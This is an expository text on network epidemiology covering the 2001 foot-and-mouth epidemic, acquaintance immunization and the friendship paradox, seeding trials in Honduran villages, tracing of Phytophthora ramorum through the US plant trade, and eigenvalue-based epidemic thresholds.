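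The cattle trade still has hubs. Fielding, McKinley and colleagues (2019), in *Contact chains of cattle farms in Great Britain*, found that individual farms acted as hubs in data from 2001 to 2015. Records can miss links because farmers have been able to move cattle between some linked holdings without reporting each movement. Orton, Bessell and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Spread Due to Sole Occupancy Authorities*, calculated that in the worst case such holdings could substantially increase the size and reach of an outbreak, though they did not know whether the holdings formed chains of transmission.

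### Later outbreaks

The disease returned to Britain in August 2007, when the virus escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in Surrey. Iain Anderson, who had led an official inquiry into the 2001 epidemic, investigated again in *Foot and Mouth Review 2007*. The outbreak reached only eight farms, all in or near Surrey, far fewer than in 2001. But vets found the disease in cattle before it had entered a market, so the outbreak did not test whether a standstill can contain an infection that has gone unnoticed in sheep.

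The European outbreaks of 2025 are similarly weak evidence, because none resembled the undetected spread through sheep markets in 2001. Germany had one outbreak, in water buffalo, and Hungary and Slovakia had 11 between them, on cattle farms.

In 2001 the epidemic also spread from Britain to France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Northern Ireland, which together had 33 infected premises. Authorities there knew from daily British reports that the disease was close, and had tightened controls on markets and slaughtered animals recently imported from Britain. Because several measures changed at once, the small total does not show how much the market controls contributed, but it does suggest that early warning was valuable.

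### The contiguous cull

By late March 2001 the markets had been closed for a month, but cases were still rising. On the advice of academic epidemiologists, the government set a target of slaughtering animals on infected premises within 24 hours and on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. The slaughter on neighbouring farms became known as the contiguous cull. It killed about 1.2 million animals, according to The Independent's *Missed warnings and panic spending*.

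Supporters of culling animals on neighbouring farms argued that these animals could already be spreading the virus before they showed signs. The University of Warwick's *Foot and Mouth Disease*, written by one of the modelling groups, maintains that early analysis had clearly shown the existing measures to be insufficient. Opponents disputed both the science and the law. Private Eye's *Not the Foot and Mouth* (2001), a polemical account, called the computer model of Roy Anderson, May's co-author on HIV, flawed. The law let ministers slaughter animals that appeared to have been exposed to infection, so the legal dispute was over whether being on a neighbouring farm counted as exposure.

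It is doubtful that the contiguous cull started the epidemic's decline, because the target took effect on 27 March, only three days before new cases peaked. An infected animal can take from two days to two weeks to show signs, so many of the farms confirmed at the peak had caught the virus before 27 March. New infections had probably stopped rising by that date or soon after. After 27 March, The Independent reports, only 34 per cent of neighbouring herds were killed within 48 hours, up from 5 per cent before. The cull may still have sped up the decline, as may quicker slaughter on infected farms, where the share meeting the deadline rose from 14 to 51 per cent.

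How much faster is hard to establish, because nobody knows how many of the culled farms would have spread the virus. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* reports that 8,570 farms were culled pre-emptively, more than four for every infected farm. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, assumed that farms culled without a diagnosis had not been infectious, even if some were infected. They call this a simplification and note that key aspects of the epidemic's course remained unexplained six years later.

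*Foot-and-mouth disease epidemiology*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, concludes that the models predicted the overall spatial spread well but were poor at identifying individual farms. This supports using them to compare regional policies. It gives much less support to slaughtering every animal on a particular farm because of its position on a map, especially if a local vet could see that a river or an empty field separated it from the infected farm.

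Vaccination was the main alternative. The government drew up plans to vaccinate cattle in Cumbria and in Dumfries and Galloway, and possibly in Devon, but did not get enough support from farmers, vets, retailers and food manufacturers. The Netherlands vaccinated animals around its infected premises, partly because it could not dispose of carcasses fast enough for an immediate cull, and slaughtered the vaccinated animals later. Its outbreak was too small to show how vaccination would have worked in Cumbria.

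### How much of the epidemic hubs explain

The 119 premises infected before the movement ban were only 6 per cent of the final total. Most of the other cases came from local spread after the markets had closed, and network hubs explain that spread poorly. But the early cases determined where local spread could begin. Infected animals had introduced the virus into 11 of the 12 clusters before the ban.

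A rough estimate of the markets' contribution assumes that each of the 119 early premises led to the same number of later cases, which works out at about 16. Preventing the 71 infections that Defra traced directly to Longtown would then have prevented about 1,200 cases in all, or 60 per cent of the epidemic. In UK Parliament's *Foot and Mouth*, a minister using data from October 2001 attributed only 11 premises directly to Longtown, which would reduce the estimate to fewer than 200 cases. Defra's larger figure comes from a later and more detailed inquiry, but dealers often resold sheep immediately after a sale, which made it difficult to tell which infections came directly from the market.

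The calculation could overestimate or underestimate the effect of preventing early infections. Several early infections in one district may have led to much the same local epidemic as a single one, so preventing some of them would have achieved less than calculated. But fewer early infections would also have left vets with more time for each outbreak, and the National Audit Office attributes many of the early delays in slaughter to the number of places infected at once.

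The epidemic of 1967–68 infected 2,364 premises, more than in 2001, but they were mainly dairy farms on the Cheshire plain. It also started in several places, because a number of pig farms had caught the virus from the same source. An epidemic can therefore reach this size in a dense farming area without sheep markets spreading it across the country. The markets and dealers of 2001 explain more clearly why the virus reached 44 counties and districts than why it infected about 2,000 premises.

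## Finding hubs without a map, 2003 to today

British authorities could find the busiest sheep markets in trade records, but nobody keeps records of friendships or sexual contacts. A health service could ask everyone how many contacts they have, but people differ in what they count as a contact. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003) proposed asking people to name a contact instead of asking how many they have.

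### Asking for a neighbour

Their method, acquaintance immunization, picks a node at random, then protects one of that node's neighbours, also picked at random, instead of the first node. It repeats this until enough nodes are protected. The method works because links lead to well-connected nodes more often than to others.

The small network below has eight people and eight links. H is the hub, with five links.

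```
A   B
 \ /
  H-----E-----F-----G
 / \   /
C   \ /
     D
```

The programme asks each person with probability 1/8, and a person with k links names each neighbour with probability 1/k. A, B and C can name only H, D names H half the time, and E names H a third of the time. H's chance of being chosen on a single draw is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/8, or 48 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if the programme picked someone at random. Protecting H isolates A, B and C and leaves the other four people in a chain.

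| Person | Links | Chosen on one draw | Named at least once if all eight answer | Named at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| E | 3 | 15% | 80% | 35% |
| F | 2 | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| D | 2 | 7% | 47% | 7% |
| G | 1 | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| A, B, C (each) | 1 | 2.5% | 20% | 0% |

F has fewer links than E but is slightly more likely to be named in a single draw, because G can only name F. Being named once is therefore only a rough guide to how many links a person has.

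The last column shows a variant that Cohen and colleagues also studied, in which the programme protects people only after two others have named them. If all eight people answer once, the basic rule protects 4.4 people on average and the variant only 1.75, and both always include the hub. People with one link can never qualify under the variant, but it takes more questions to find each person to protect.

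### How many nodes the method must protect

Cohen and colleagues first considered an infection that crosses every link it can. Let p be the number of questions asked per node. A neighbour with k links fails to name a particular node with probability exp(−p/k), and ν is the average of this probability over the nodes that random links lead to. A node with k links then escapes protection with probability ν^k. The infection cannot spread widely if

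Σ (k − 1) × kP(k)/⟨k⟩ × ν^(k−2) × exp(−2p/k) < 1

Without the last two factors, the sum is the average number of onward links from a node the infection reaches. The factor ν^(k−2) is the probability that none of the node's other neighbours named it. The last factor is the probability that the node named neither the neighbour that infected it nor the next one in the chain, because any neighbour it named would be immune.

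In a scale-free network with γ of 3 or less, the sum would be infinite without protection. Once the programme asks anyone at all, ν is below 1, so ν^(k−2) shrinks exponentially as k grows and the sum becomes finite. Acquaintance immunization restores the threshold because it is least likely to miss the largest hubs, whereas a campaign that misses a tenth of the hubs regardless of their degree does not restore it.

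For γ between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues found that acquaintance immunization reduces the critical share from practically 100 per cent to about 25 per cent. They estimated that the share of nodes that must be asked to name a neighbour is 81 per cent for γ = 2.5, 52 per cent for γ = 3 and 28 per cent for γ = 3.5. Asking each node for more than one neighbour lowers these figures to about 40, 30 and 20 per cent.

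Most infections do not cross every link, and a weaker one requires less protection. In the Barabási–Albert network used earlier, with a million nodes and m = 3, mean-field theory gives

R0 = mλ × ∫ exp(−ck)/k dk

with the integral running from m to infinity. Here c is the average number of times a node is named per link, so a node with k links escapes with probability exp(−ck). Setting R0 to 1 gives c, and c gives the share of nodes protected.

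| Rule | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 81% |
| Named at least once | 4% | 27% |
| Named at least twice | 0.9% | 18% |
| Highest degree first | 0.13% | 7% |

Asking for names recovers most, but not all, of the advantage of targeting. At λ = 0.25, the basic rule protects 99.7 per cent of nodes with 100 links, but also 16 per cent of nodes with three links. These are far more numerous and use up most of the doses. The variant avoids some of this waste but must question about 85 per cent of the nodes, against 35 per cent for the basic rule. The true shares are probably higher than those in the table, since the same theory underestimated the share for targeted immunization by more than half.

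Asking people a better question could narrow the gap. If everyone in the drawn network named their best-connected neighbour instead of a random one, H's chance on a single draw would rise from 48 to 63 per cent. In *Improving immunization strategies*, Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007) report a method that uses only local information and is practically as efficient as full targeting. For networks where some links carry more traffic than others, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues cite a result that favours protecting neighbours at the end of the strongest links.

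### Friends as an early warning

The method relies on the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Feld found this pattern among American schoolgirls, and it also holds in much larger networks. *Temporal dynamics of the friendship paradox in a smartphone communication network* (Wang, Lizardo and Hachen, 2025) cites a survey in which Facebook users had 245 friends on average, while their friends averaged 359.

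The paradox is about averages and need not hold for most individuals. *The multi-level friendship paradox for sparse random graphs* (2025) points out that nodes with more links than their neighbours' average can vastly outnumber the rest. For example, if every pair but one in a group of ten people are friends, eight of the ten have nine friends each, slightly more than their friends' average of 8.8. The paradox still holds narrowly for the group as a whole.

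Well-connected people also tend to catch an infection earlier than others, so their illnesses could give early warning of an epidemic. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, tested this at Harvard College during the autumn 2009 influenza season. From September to December, they followed 319 randomly chosen students and 425 others whom those students had named as friends.

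Based on diagnoses at the university health service, the epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends (95 per cent confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6 days). The difference became statistically significant on day 16, which was 46 days before the estimated peak. Students' ratings of their own popularity gave no comparable lead, which supports asking people about others instead of themselves.

Self-reported symptoms gave a lead of only 3.2 days. The health service had diagnosed 8 per cent of the students, about 60 people, while 32 per cent reported an illness that met the definition of flu. The longer lead in diagnoses may therefore partly reflect who went to the doctor and how soon. Christakis and Fowler report that the self-reports showed a significant lead on day 39, which was 83 days before the estimated peak in self-reported cases. But regular symptom surveys began only on day 53, so nobody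 could have detected this lead at the time. The estimated peak also falls on the last day of the study, though the national epidemic had peaked in late October.

Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, applied the idea to six months of Twitter data from 2009, covering 40 million users. They drew five random samples of 50,000 users and compared each with a group of the same size made up of accounts that its members followed. The followed accounts were first to use 30 of the 32 most widespread hashtags they examined, and their lead averaged 7.1 days across all 32.

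Part of this lead arose because the followed accounts tweeted more, averaging 154 tweets to the random accounts' 55, so they would have used many hashtags earlier even without contagion. Garcia-Herranz and colleagues checked this for 24 new hashtags by shuffling the times of all tweets. For about 65 per cent of the hashtags, the observed lead fell outside the range that shuffling produced. Lead times ranged from 20 days to a few hours or nothing, which would make a single warning hard to rely on.

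A small sample contains too few cases to show a difference between the friends and the random group, and in a very large sample the two groups are mostly the same people. *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* compares friends, hubs and random people in simulations, and finds that the best group to monitor depends on the network, R0 and the purpose. Hubs give the earliest and most accurate warning when R0 is low, but can mislead when it is high or when the population is divided into communities.

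### Trials in Honduran villages

The largest experiments with nominated friends have tried to spread healthy behaviour, not to stop an infection. *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2012 trial that introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water to 32 villages in rural Honduras, with 5,773 participants. For each product, the researchers assigned nine villages to each of three ways of choosing the first 5 per cent of recipients: villagers picked at random, the villagers named by the most others, or a friend of each randomly picked villager. Recipients got four tickets to give to friends or relatives, who could exchange a ticket for the product and four more tickets.

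| First recipients | Average times named, relative to random | Multivitamin tickets used | Chlorine tickets used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random villagers | 1.0 | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Friends of random villagers | 1.4 | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Most-named villagers | 2.2 | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Nomination raised the use of multivitamin tickets by 8.1 percentage points over random choice. This figure was calculated as if tickets were independent, although whole villages were assigned to each method. In a model that allowed for differences between villages, people in the nomination villages still used the first round of tickets 1.65 times as fast as people in the random-choice villages, with a wide confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.47. There was no significant difference in the second round.

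Choosing friends made no difference to the uptake of chlorine. Kim and colleagues suggest that people readily accepted vitamins, whereas purifying water took several steps and meant finding a new use for a product they associated with laundry. People may adopt such a habit only after hearing about it from several others, and the SIS and SIR models do not allow for this requirement.

The result for the most-named villagers is harder to reconcile with the theory. If friends did better simply because they had more links, the most-named villagers should have done better still, but they did worse than villagers chosen at random. Kim and colleagues suggest that popular people know one another, so their tickets circulated in an "echo chamber". Lee and Jo describe a simulation with the opposite result, based on data on drinking among 4,819 American high-school students. Campaigns aimed at the most-named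 students reduced drinking more than campaigns aimed at random students, while three strategies based on friends did no better than random selection.

Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, ran a much larger trial, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited selected households for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and the care of young children. The share of households selected varied by village from none to all. In the villages between these extremes, health workers visited either random households or the nominated friends of random households. Two years after the start, the researchers surveyed all participants, visited or not, on 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practices.

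For each measure, Airoldi and Christakis estimated how many households had to take part for a village to do about as well as one where every household took part. Nomination required fewer households than random choice for 34 of the 117 measures, with an average reduction of 7.4 per cent. For example, to teach villagers that fathers should accompany mothers to prenatal appointments, the programme needed 32 per cent of households under nomination and 39 per cent under random choice. For the belief that women should be at least 18 when they have their first child, it needed 32 per cent under either method.

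For 84 of the 117 measures, the visits had no clear effect on the households that received them, so there was little to spread. Nomination had a discernible advantage for only 12 of the other 33. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only households that had received at least 15 visits, nomination did better on 93 of the 117 measures, but the average reduction was only 2.9 per cent. This analysis is also less reliable, because households that completed the visits may differ from those that did not.

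Asking other questions may identify better spreaders. In *Algorithms for Seeding Social Networks*, Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022) included pairs of a random woman and her friend in a trial with 2,491 women in Mumbai, reasoning that two people can reinforce each other. *The friendship paradox* (2026) describes experiments by Banerjee and colleagues in which villagers named good "gossips". Information spread substantially further from these people than from random villagers or people of high status.

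This evidence for acquaintance immunization is indirect. The trials confirm that a nominated friend has more links than a random person. In the villages Kim and colleagues studied, nominated friends received 1.4 times as many nominations as random people. But the trials do not test whether vaccinating these friends stops an infection, and the best people for starting a spread are often not the best ones for blocking it.

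### When nominations fail

The method has no advantage over random immunization if all nodes have the same degree k. Both then stop the infection when (k − 1)(1 − f) < 1, where f is the share of nodes protected. In the rewired ring network, where degrees varied only slightly, a neighbour has 6.5 links on average, compared with 6 for a randomly chosen node, so asking for names would gain little. Cohen and colleagues found a considerable gain for some fairly narrow distributions, but these had a mean of about three links, so a difference of one or two was already large.

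Hubs that link mainly to other hubs are also harder to find. In the made-up population from the gonorrhoea section, the core is 2 per cent of people. Under proportionate mixing, a random person who names a random partner names a core member 29 per cent of the time. This falls to 15 per cent if people reserve half of their partnerships for their own group, and to 2 per cent, no better than choosing people at random, if the core is completely separate. Cohen and colleagues found that their method remained effective in networks where hubs had a moderate tendency to link to other hubs, but they did not test a closed core.

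Wrong or missing names do less damage if the errors are spread evenly. If people withhold half of all names at random, asking twice as many people largely makes up for it, because a hub has many neighbours who could name it. The method fails if everyone has the same reason not to name a hub, such as a drug dealer or a sex worker. The wording of the question can also bias answers. Christakis and Fowler asked for friends who "would like to participate", which probably favoured sociable and cooperative students.

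Contacts that change quickly are a problem only if the hubs change too. A market remains a hub even if different farms buy there each week, and vaccinating a sex worker is useful even if none of this month's clients return. But a person who has many partners for one summer may have few by the time the programme reaches them. Cohen and colleagues' calculations assume that the network doesn't change.

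### Privacy and consent

Asking for one or two names requires much less personal information than mapping a whole network. Garcia-Herranz and colleagues make this a main argument for their method, which monitors a small sample of accounts instead of collecting everyone's data. But each name identifies someone who has not yet agreed to take part. At Harvard, all 744 participants gave written consent, but the researchers ended up with a partial map of 1,789 identified students, more than a thousand of whom had not enrolled.

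An offer of vaccination can also reveal that somebody named the recipient, which is sensitive if the link is sexual or illegal. Cohen and colleagues suggest vaccinating a few randomly chosen people directly and occasionally skipping someone who has been named, so that nobody can be sure why they did or did not receive an offer. The programme should decide whether to skip a person each time they are named, so that a hub named by many people will almost certainly receive an offer eventually. Permanently excluding a random tenth of the people named would leave a tenth of the hubs unprotected.

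The tickets in Kim and colleagues' trial suggest another solution. A health service could give randomly chosen people an invitation to pass on to a friend, and would learn who the friend was only if the friend came forward. However, people might invite a friend who was likely to accept instead of choosing one at random.

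## Plant nurseries and Phytophthora ramorum, from the 1990s to today

Nurseries record the plants they ship, but nobody has combined these records into a national map like that of the British sheep trade. American inspectors usually ask for the records only after finding an infected plant. Since 2004, inspectors have used them many times to trace *Phytophthora ramorum*, an organism that kills oaks and spreads between states on garden shrubs.

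### The organism and its hosts

*P. ramorum* is a water mould, which resembles a fungus but is more closely related to brown algae. Its spores spread in wind-blown rain and wet soil. In tanoaks and several species of oak, it causes trunk cankers that bleed dark sap, and an infected tree can take years to die. This disease, sudden oak death, was first noticed in California in 1995. By 2021 it had killed around 48 million trees on the West Coast, according to The New Republic's *The Diseased Rhododendrons That Triggered a Federal Plant Hunt*. In Britain, *P. ramorum* has devastated plantations of Japanese larch.

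On rhododendrons, camellias and many other shrubs, *Phytophthora ramorum* often causes little more than brown spots on the leaves. Buyers can easily overlook the spots, and a recently infected plant may not have any yet. In *Stopping the Rot*, the forest pathologist Matteo Garbelotto compares the spread of the infection in the United States with its spread in Europe, where it had followed the routes of the ornamental plant trade.

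### The shipments of 2004

The US government began regulating *P. ramorum* in 2002. Two years later, inspectors found it at two large nurseries in southern California that had shipped plants throughout the country, according to the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). *Population Genetic Analysis Infers Migration Pathways of Phytophthora ramorum in US Nurseries* (Goss, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) reports that in 2004 one large Californian nursery sent millions of potentially infected plants to more than 1,200 nurseries in 39 states.

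A find of this kind starts a trace-forward investigation, in which the infected nursery lists all the susceptible plants it has shipped in the past 12 months and inspectors visit the buyers. A trace-back investigation follows the nursery's own purchases to their source. Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors tracing shipments forward from West Coast nurseries found infected plants in 12 other states. The 2004 finds were traced to California, except for two in Connecticut and one in Maryland, which were traced to Oregon.

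The true number was probably higher, because inspectors can only test plants they can still find. In 2020, inspectors in Washington State traced a shipment from another state and found that shops had already sold most of the plants to unknown buyers. They found 37 rhododendrons in private gardens, and at least six of these plants were infected, according to the California Oak Mortality Task Force's *USA Phytophthora ramorum Nursery Chronology* (2026).

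### Tracing the lineages

Goss and colleagues checked the shipping records against the organism's DNA. They analysed 279 samples collected in 19 states between 2004 and 2007, comparing short stretches of repetitive DNA whose length changes quickly. Nobody had seen *P. ramorum* reproduce sexually in nurseries, so samples with matching repeats probably had a recent common ancestor.

Every sample belonged to the NA1, NA2 or EU1 lineage. These lineages have evolved separately for at least 100,000 years, which suggests three separate introductions to North America and Europe. The 228 NA1 samples fell into two groups, one typical of Connecticut, Oregon and Washington and the other of California and the remaining states. These groups match two routes east suggested by the shipping records. The most common NA1 genotype turned up in 14 of the 19 states, as one would expect if a few shipments had started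 most of the infections.

The genetic evidence is less informative about individual shipments. The two groups differ mainly at three rapidly changing sites, so unrelated samples can look alike and related ones can look different. Of the 53 NA1 genotypes, 36 occurred in only one state, probably because many had arisen there after the organism arrived. EU1 and NA2 hardly varied, which makes them difficult to trace. The method can support a route inferred from shipping records, but it is a poor way to establish one without them.

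Evidence from Europe suggests that the organism also moved between nurseries and the wild. Pautasso and Jeger (2014), in *Network epidemiology and plant trade networks*, cite a study of England and Wales from 2003 to 2006, in which infected nurseries and garden centres tended to be within a kilometre of infected woods and historic gardens. Spread in either direction could produce that pattern. In Ireland, the most common genotype appeared first on rhododendrons in nurseries and later on larch in forests, according to a study by Mainello-Land and colleagues summarized by the California Oak Mortality Task Force (2026). In the United States, inspectors had found NA2 only in nurseries until 2021, when it was found in trees more than 20 miles north of Oregon's quarantine area.

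### Rhododendrons in the Midwest, 2019

In April 2019 a state inspector noticed brown spots on a rhododendron at a Walmart in Indiana. The New Republic reports that officials traced the plant to a shipment of about 200,000 plants from a broker in Oklahoma, who had bought plants from a nursery in Washington State. Plants from the shipment had gone to more than 70 Walmarts and 18 Rural King stores in Indiana alone.

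Federal laboratories confirmed more than 250 positive samples from 14 states that year. Most of the infected plants came from two nurseries, which might have shipped infected stock to 28 states. The trace-forward investigation was the programme's largest in over a decade. The infection had again spread through businesses with many customers, but this time one of them was a broker that both bought and sold plants.

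### Detections in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 APHIS confirmed *P. ramorum* at 24 nurseries in seven states. The 11 that traded across state lines accounted for 305 of the year's 387 positive samples. Nine trace investigations extended to 17 states and one foreign province. The California Oak Mortality Task Force credits tracing with finding 11 newly infected nurseries. It lists another ten as previously positive and four as having an older history of infection. These add up to 25 rather than 24, so it may have counted one nursery twice. Minnesota had its first detection late in the year.

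By August 2026 Oregon had found 13 infected nurseries, six of them interstate wholesalers and seven local retailers. California had found seven through spring inspections and one trace-back. California's count varies greatly from year to year. The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Chronology of Phytophthora ramorum Positive Nurseries in California* lists 2 infected nurseries in 2016, 16 in 2017, none in 2022 and 8 in 2025. Seven of those eight were in quarantined counties, where the organism also lives in the wild, so the plant trade may not have brought it to all of them.

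### Simulated trade networks

In a one-way trade, hubs lower the epidemic threshold only if they both buy and sell a lot. In *Disease spread in small-size directed networks* (2009), Jeger, Pautasso and colleagues examined whether this also holds in small networks, with *P. ramorum* as one of their examples. They simulated networks of 100 and 500 nodes, with one probability that an infection persisted in a node and another that it spread along each outgoing link.

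They compared six kinds of network. Three had no hubs. In one of them, nodes were linked to near neighbours, in another to near neighbours plus a few distant nodes, and in the third at random. The other three were scale-free. In the first, nodes with many incoming links also had many outgoing links, in the second they had few, and in the third the two numbers were unrelated.

The epidemic threshold fell as the correlation between incoming and outgoing links rose, except in sparsely connected networks, where clustering also mattered. Scale-free networks had a lower threshold than the others only if the correlation was positive. If it was negative, their threshold could be higher than that of a network without hubs.

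The size of an epidemic depended on where the infection started, but the threshold did not. In related simulations that Pautasso and Jeger describe, epidemic size depended strongly on the first infected node's number of outgoing links, whatever the structure of the network. A nursery that grows its own stock and ships to 1,200 others therefore hardly affects the threshold, but a single infection there can cause outbreaks across the country. Inspectors should rank nurseries by outgoing links alone to prevent another outbreak like the one in 2004, and by incoming times outgoing links to keep an infection from circulating.

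A second study, *Disease spread in small-size directed trade networks*, divided 100 nodes into producers, wholesalers and retailers. If a producer buys from nobody or a retailer sells only to the public, its number of incoming links times its number of outgoing links is zero, so only wholesalers lower the threshold. In the simulated networks without hubs, a larger share of wholesalers was associated with a higher correlation between the two kinds of link, which made spread easier. In scale-free networks the mix generally mattered less, because a few hubs determined the outcome. The study recommends concentrating disease control on the middle tier. The Oklahoma broker of 2019 belonged to that tier, but the Californian nurseries of 2004 may have been mainly producers.

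### How little is known about the real trade

These results come from invented networks. Pautasso and Jeger wrote in 2014 that traders treat their contacts as commercially sensitive, so researchers did not know which kind of network the real trade resembles. Trace-forward and trace-back records could help reconstruct the real network, but nobody had used them for this. The reconstruction would also be biased, because the records start from infected nurseries.

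*Pest risk assessment of Radopholus similis for the EU territory*, which covers a root-damaging worm, had the same problem. It found no data on plant movements between greenhouses, so its experts estimated that an infected greenhouse would pass plants to ten others a year. It noted that simulations of plant trade had used similar numbers, but those were assumptions too. One of its examples does suggest that hubs exist, since a single company supplied about 60 per cent of the market for young *Anthurium* plants.

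Researchers have measured some smaller networks. *Modeling Epidemics in Seed Systems and Landscapes To Guide Management Strategies* uses observed trade in sweet potato planting material in northern Uganda. Such a network provides little information about the trade in American garden shrubs, which pass through brokers and national retail chains.

### Inspecting the shippers

American rules come close to targeting hubs, although they don't measure how many links a nursery has. From 2005 the federal government required inspections of nurseries in California, Oregon and Washington that shipped susceptible plants. APHIS (2014) revised the requirements for nurseries in the regulated parts of those states and set rules for nurseries elsewhere that test positive. An infected nursery must destroy infected plants and deal with contaminated soil. If it ships to other states, it must also sign a compliance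 agreement and usually has to pass six inspections in a row to be released. Nurseries can avoid federal regulation by giving up interstate sales, which removes their links to other states but doesn't make the nurseries themselves safer. Nine nurseries in Washington had done this by 2023.

In 2020 APHIS raised the number of samples required of large interstate shippers under these agreements from 199 to 332. The aim was a 95 per cent chance of detecting the organism if 1 per cent of plants are infected. If inspectors choose plants at random and the test never misses an infection, the chance of finding at least one infected plant is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the infected share and n the number of samples.

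| Share of plants infected | 199 samples | 332 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 28% |

A nursery with 200,000 susceptible plants, 200 of them infected, would therefore pass a single inspection 72 per cent of the time, and six in a row about 14 per cent of the time if the infected share stayed the same. Inspectors improve their chances of finding the infection by looking for plants with symptoms. But the same number of samples leaves more infected plants undetected at a larger nursery, which also ships to more customers.

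No one has tested whether concentrating inspections on hubs works better than spreading the same effort evenly. Pautasso and Jeger recommend targeting hubs in the plant trade, but the support they cite comes from livestock diseases and invasive animals. Goss and colleagues found fewer infected nurseries and less genetic diversity in the pathogen on the West Coast in 2007 than in earlier years, which suggests that inspection and eradication were working. But the rules covered both small and large shippers, and there was no comparison group. The 2019 shipments show that large suppliers could still spread the organism after more than a decade of inspections.

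### Survival in soil and water

A clean shipper can become infected again through its suppliers. In early 2026, inspectors traced an infected camellia at one Californian nursery to a second nursery outside the quarantined counties, where they found the organism on several camellia varieties. A small grower with few customers can therefore undo the protection of a large nursery by supplying it with infected plants.

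Small growers' sites can also stay infected for years. *Phytophthora* species produce both long-lived spores and swimming spores, and *Susceptibility of Leaves from Commercially Important Ornamental Shrubs to Artificial Inoculation* links these to the species' persistence in soil, water and plant debris. At a botanical garden in Kitsap County, Washington, the last infected plant of one outbreak was found in February 2016, but three water samples tested positive in early 2020. At a nursery in Linn County, Oregon, inspectors found the organism in 26 plant samples, 18 soil samples and a puddle. The owner agreed to destroy about 2,000 plants and then closed the site. Other growers have steamed the soil, heated it in the sun or covered it with cement.

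A made-up example shows how much persistence matters. Suppose inspectors keep every large shipper free of infection, but each small nursery supplies three others, and the infection has a 10 per cent chance of crossing each of these links each year. If nurseries eliminate the infection within a year, R0 is 0.3 and the infection dies out. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year's clean-up, it lasts ten years on average. Its chance of crossing a given link in that time is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 53 per cent, so R0 is about 1.6 and the infection can keep spreading among small nurseries without any hubs.

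Repeat infections are common. Six of the eight previously infected nurseries that California inspected in spring 2026 tested positive again, as did eight Oregon nurseries with earlier detections. Either the organism had survived there or new plants had brought it back, and genotypes can help to distinguish the two. An earlier study that Goss and colleagues cite found that Oregon's nursery infections of 2003 and 2004 shared no genotypes, which suggests that eradication had succeeded. But 4 of the 13 genotypes that Goss and colleagues found in the state from 2004 to 2007 appeared in more than one year, so some infections may have survived.

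Water can also carry the organism out of a nursery, a route that shipping records don't show. The California Oak Mortality Task Force's *COMTF Report February 2025* (2025) describes a contaminated stream in Alabama associated with a previously infected nursery. Nearly 600 later samples from eastern streams, taken between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, were all negative. Inspecting nurseries does not stop the organism from spreading from tree to tree where it is established in forests, as it is in Oregon. The State of Oregon's *SOD update* reports 54 new infestations there in 2025 at or beyond the edge of the generally infested area.

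Buyers can reduce the risk by isolating new plants. A botanical garden in Kitsap County holds susceptible plants in a separate area and checks them for symptoms before planting. These checks caught an infected shrub in November 2025 and an infected rhododendron in March 2026. After the second find, the garden destroyed everything in the holding area, and all samples from around that area tested negative.

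## Corrections to the threshold theory, 2003 to 2026

The mean-field theory behind the threshold λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ handles repeat infections badly because it does not track where an infection has just been. Such infections are common in plant nurseries, which often test positive for *P. ramorum* again after being cleared. Suppose a hub infects several dozen neighbours and then recovers while they are still infected. Any of them can reinfect it, but mean-field theory assumes that each of the hub's links leads to an infected node with only the network-wide probability, which is close to zero early in an outbreak. This assumption would be correct if nodes exchanged neighbours much faster than the infection spread. On a network with fixed links, it can lead to badly underestimating how long an infection survives around a hub.

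### A threshold that uses the actual links

In 2003 the computer scientist Wang and his co-workers proposed a theory that keeps every link in place. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, pointed out that physicists had largely overlooked this and related results. The theory has one equation for each node instead of one for each degree. If ρi is the probability that node i is infected,

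dρi/dt = −ρi + λ(1 − ρi) × (sum of ρj over all neighbours j of node i)

While the infection is rare, 1 − ρi is practically 1. The infection then grows if λΛ1 exceeds 1, where Λ1 is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the network's table of links. The threshold is therefore

λc ≈ 1/Λ1

Λ1 measures how quickly the number of routes through the network grows with their length. For long routes that return to their starting node, with repeated visits allowed, each extra step multiplies the number of routes by Λ1 on average. If every node has six links, Λ1 is 6 and the threshold is 1/6, as in the equal-degree theory.

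In a star whose hub has k neighbours, a route from the hub can go to any neighbour but must then return. Every two steps multiply the number of routes by k, so each step multiplies it by √k on average. Linking the neighbours to other nodes can only add routes, so any network with a node of degree k has a Λ1 of at least √k, and 1/Λ1 is at most 1/√k.

In a large random power-law network, Λ1 is roughly the larger of √kmax and ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where kmax is the largest degree. The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ grows as kmax to the power 3 − γ, which is faster than √kmax only if γ is below 2.5. The mean-field formula therefore still holds for γ between 2 and 2.5. Above 2.5, the largest hub determines Λ1, even when γ is above 3 and mean-field theory predicts a positive threshold for an infinite network.

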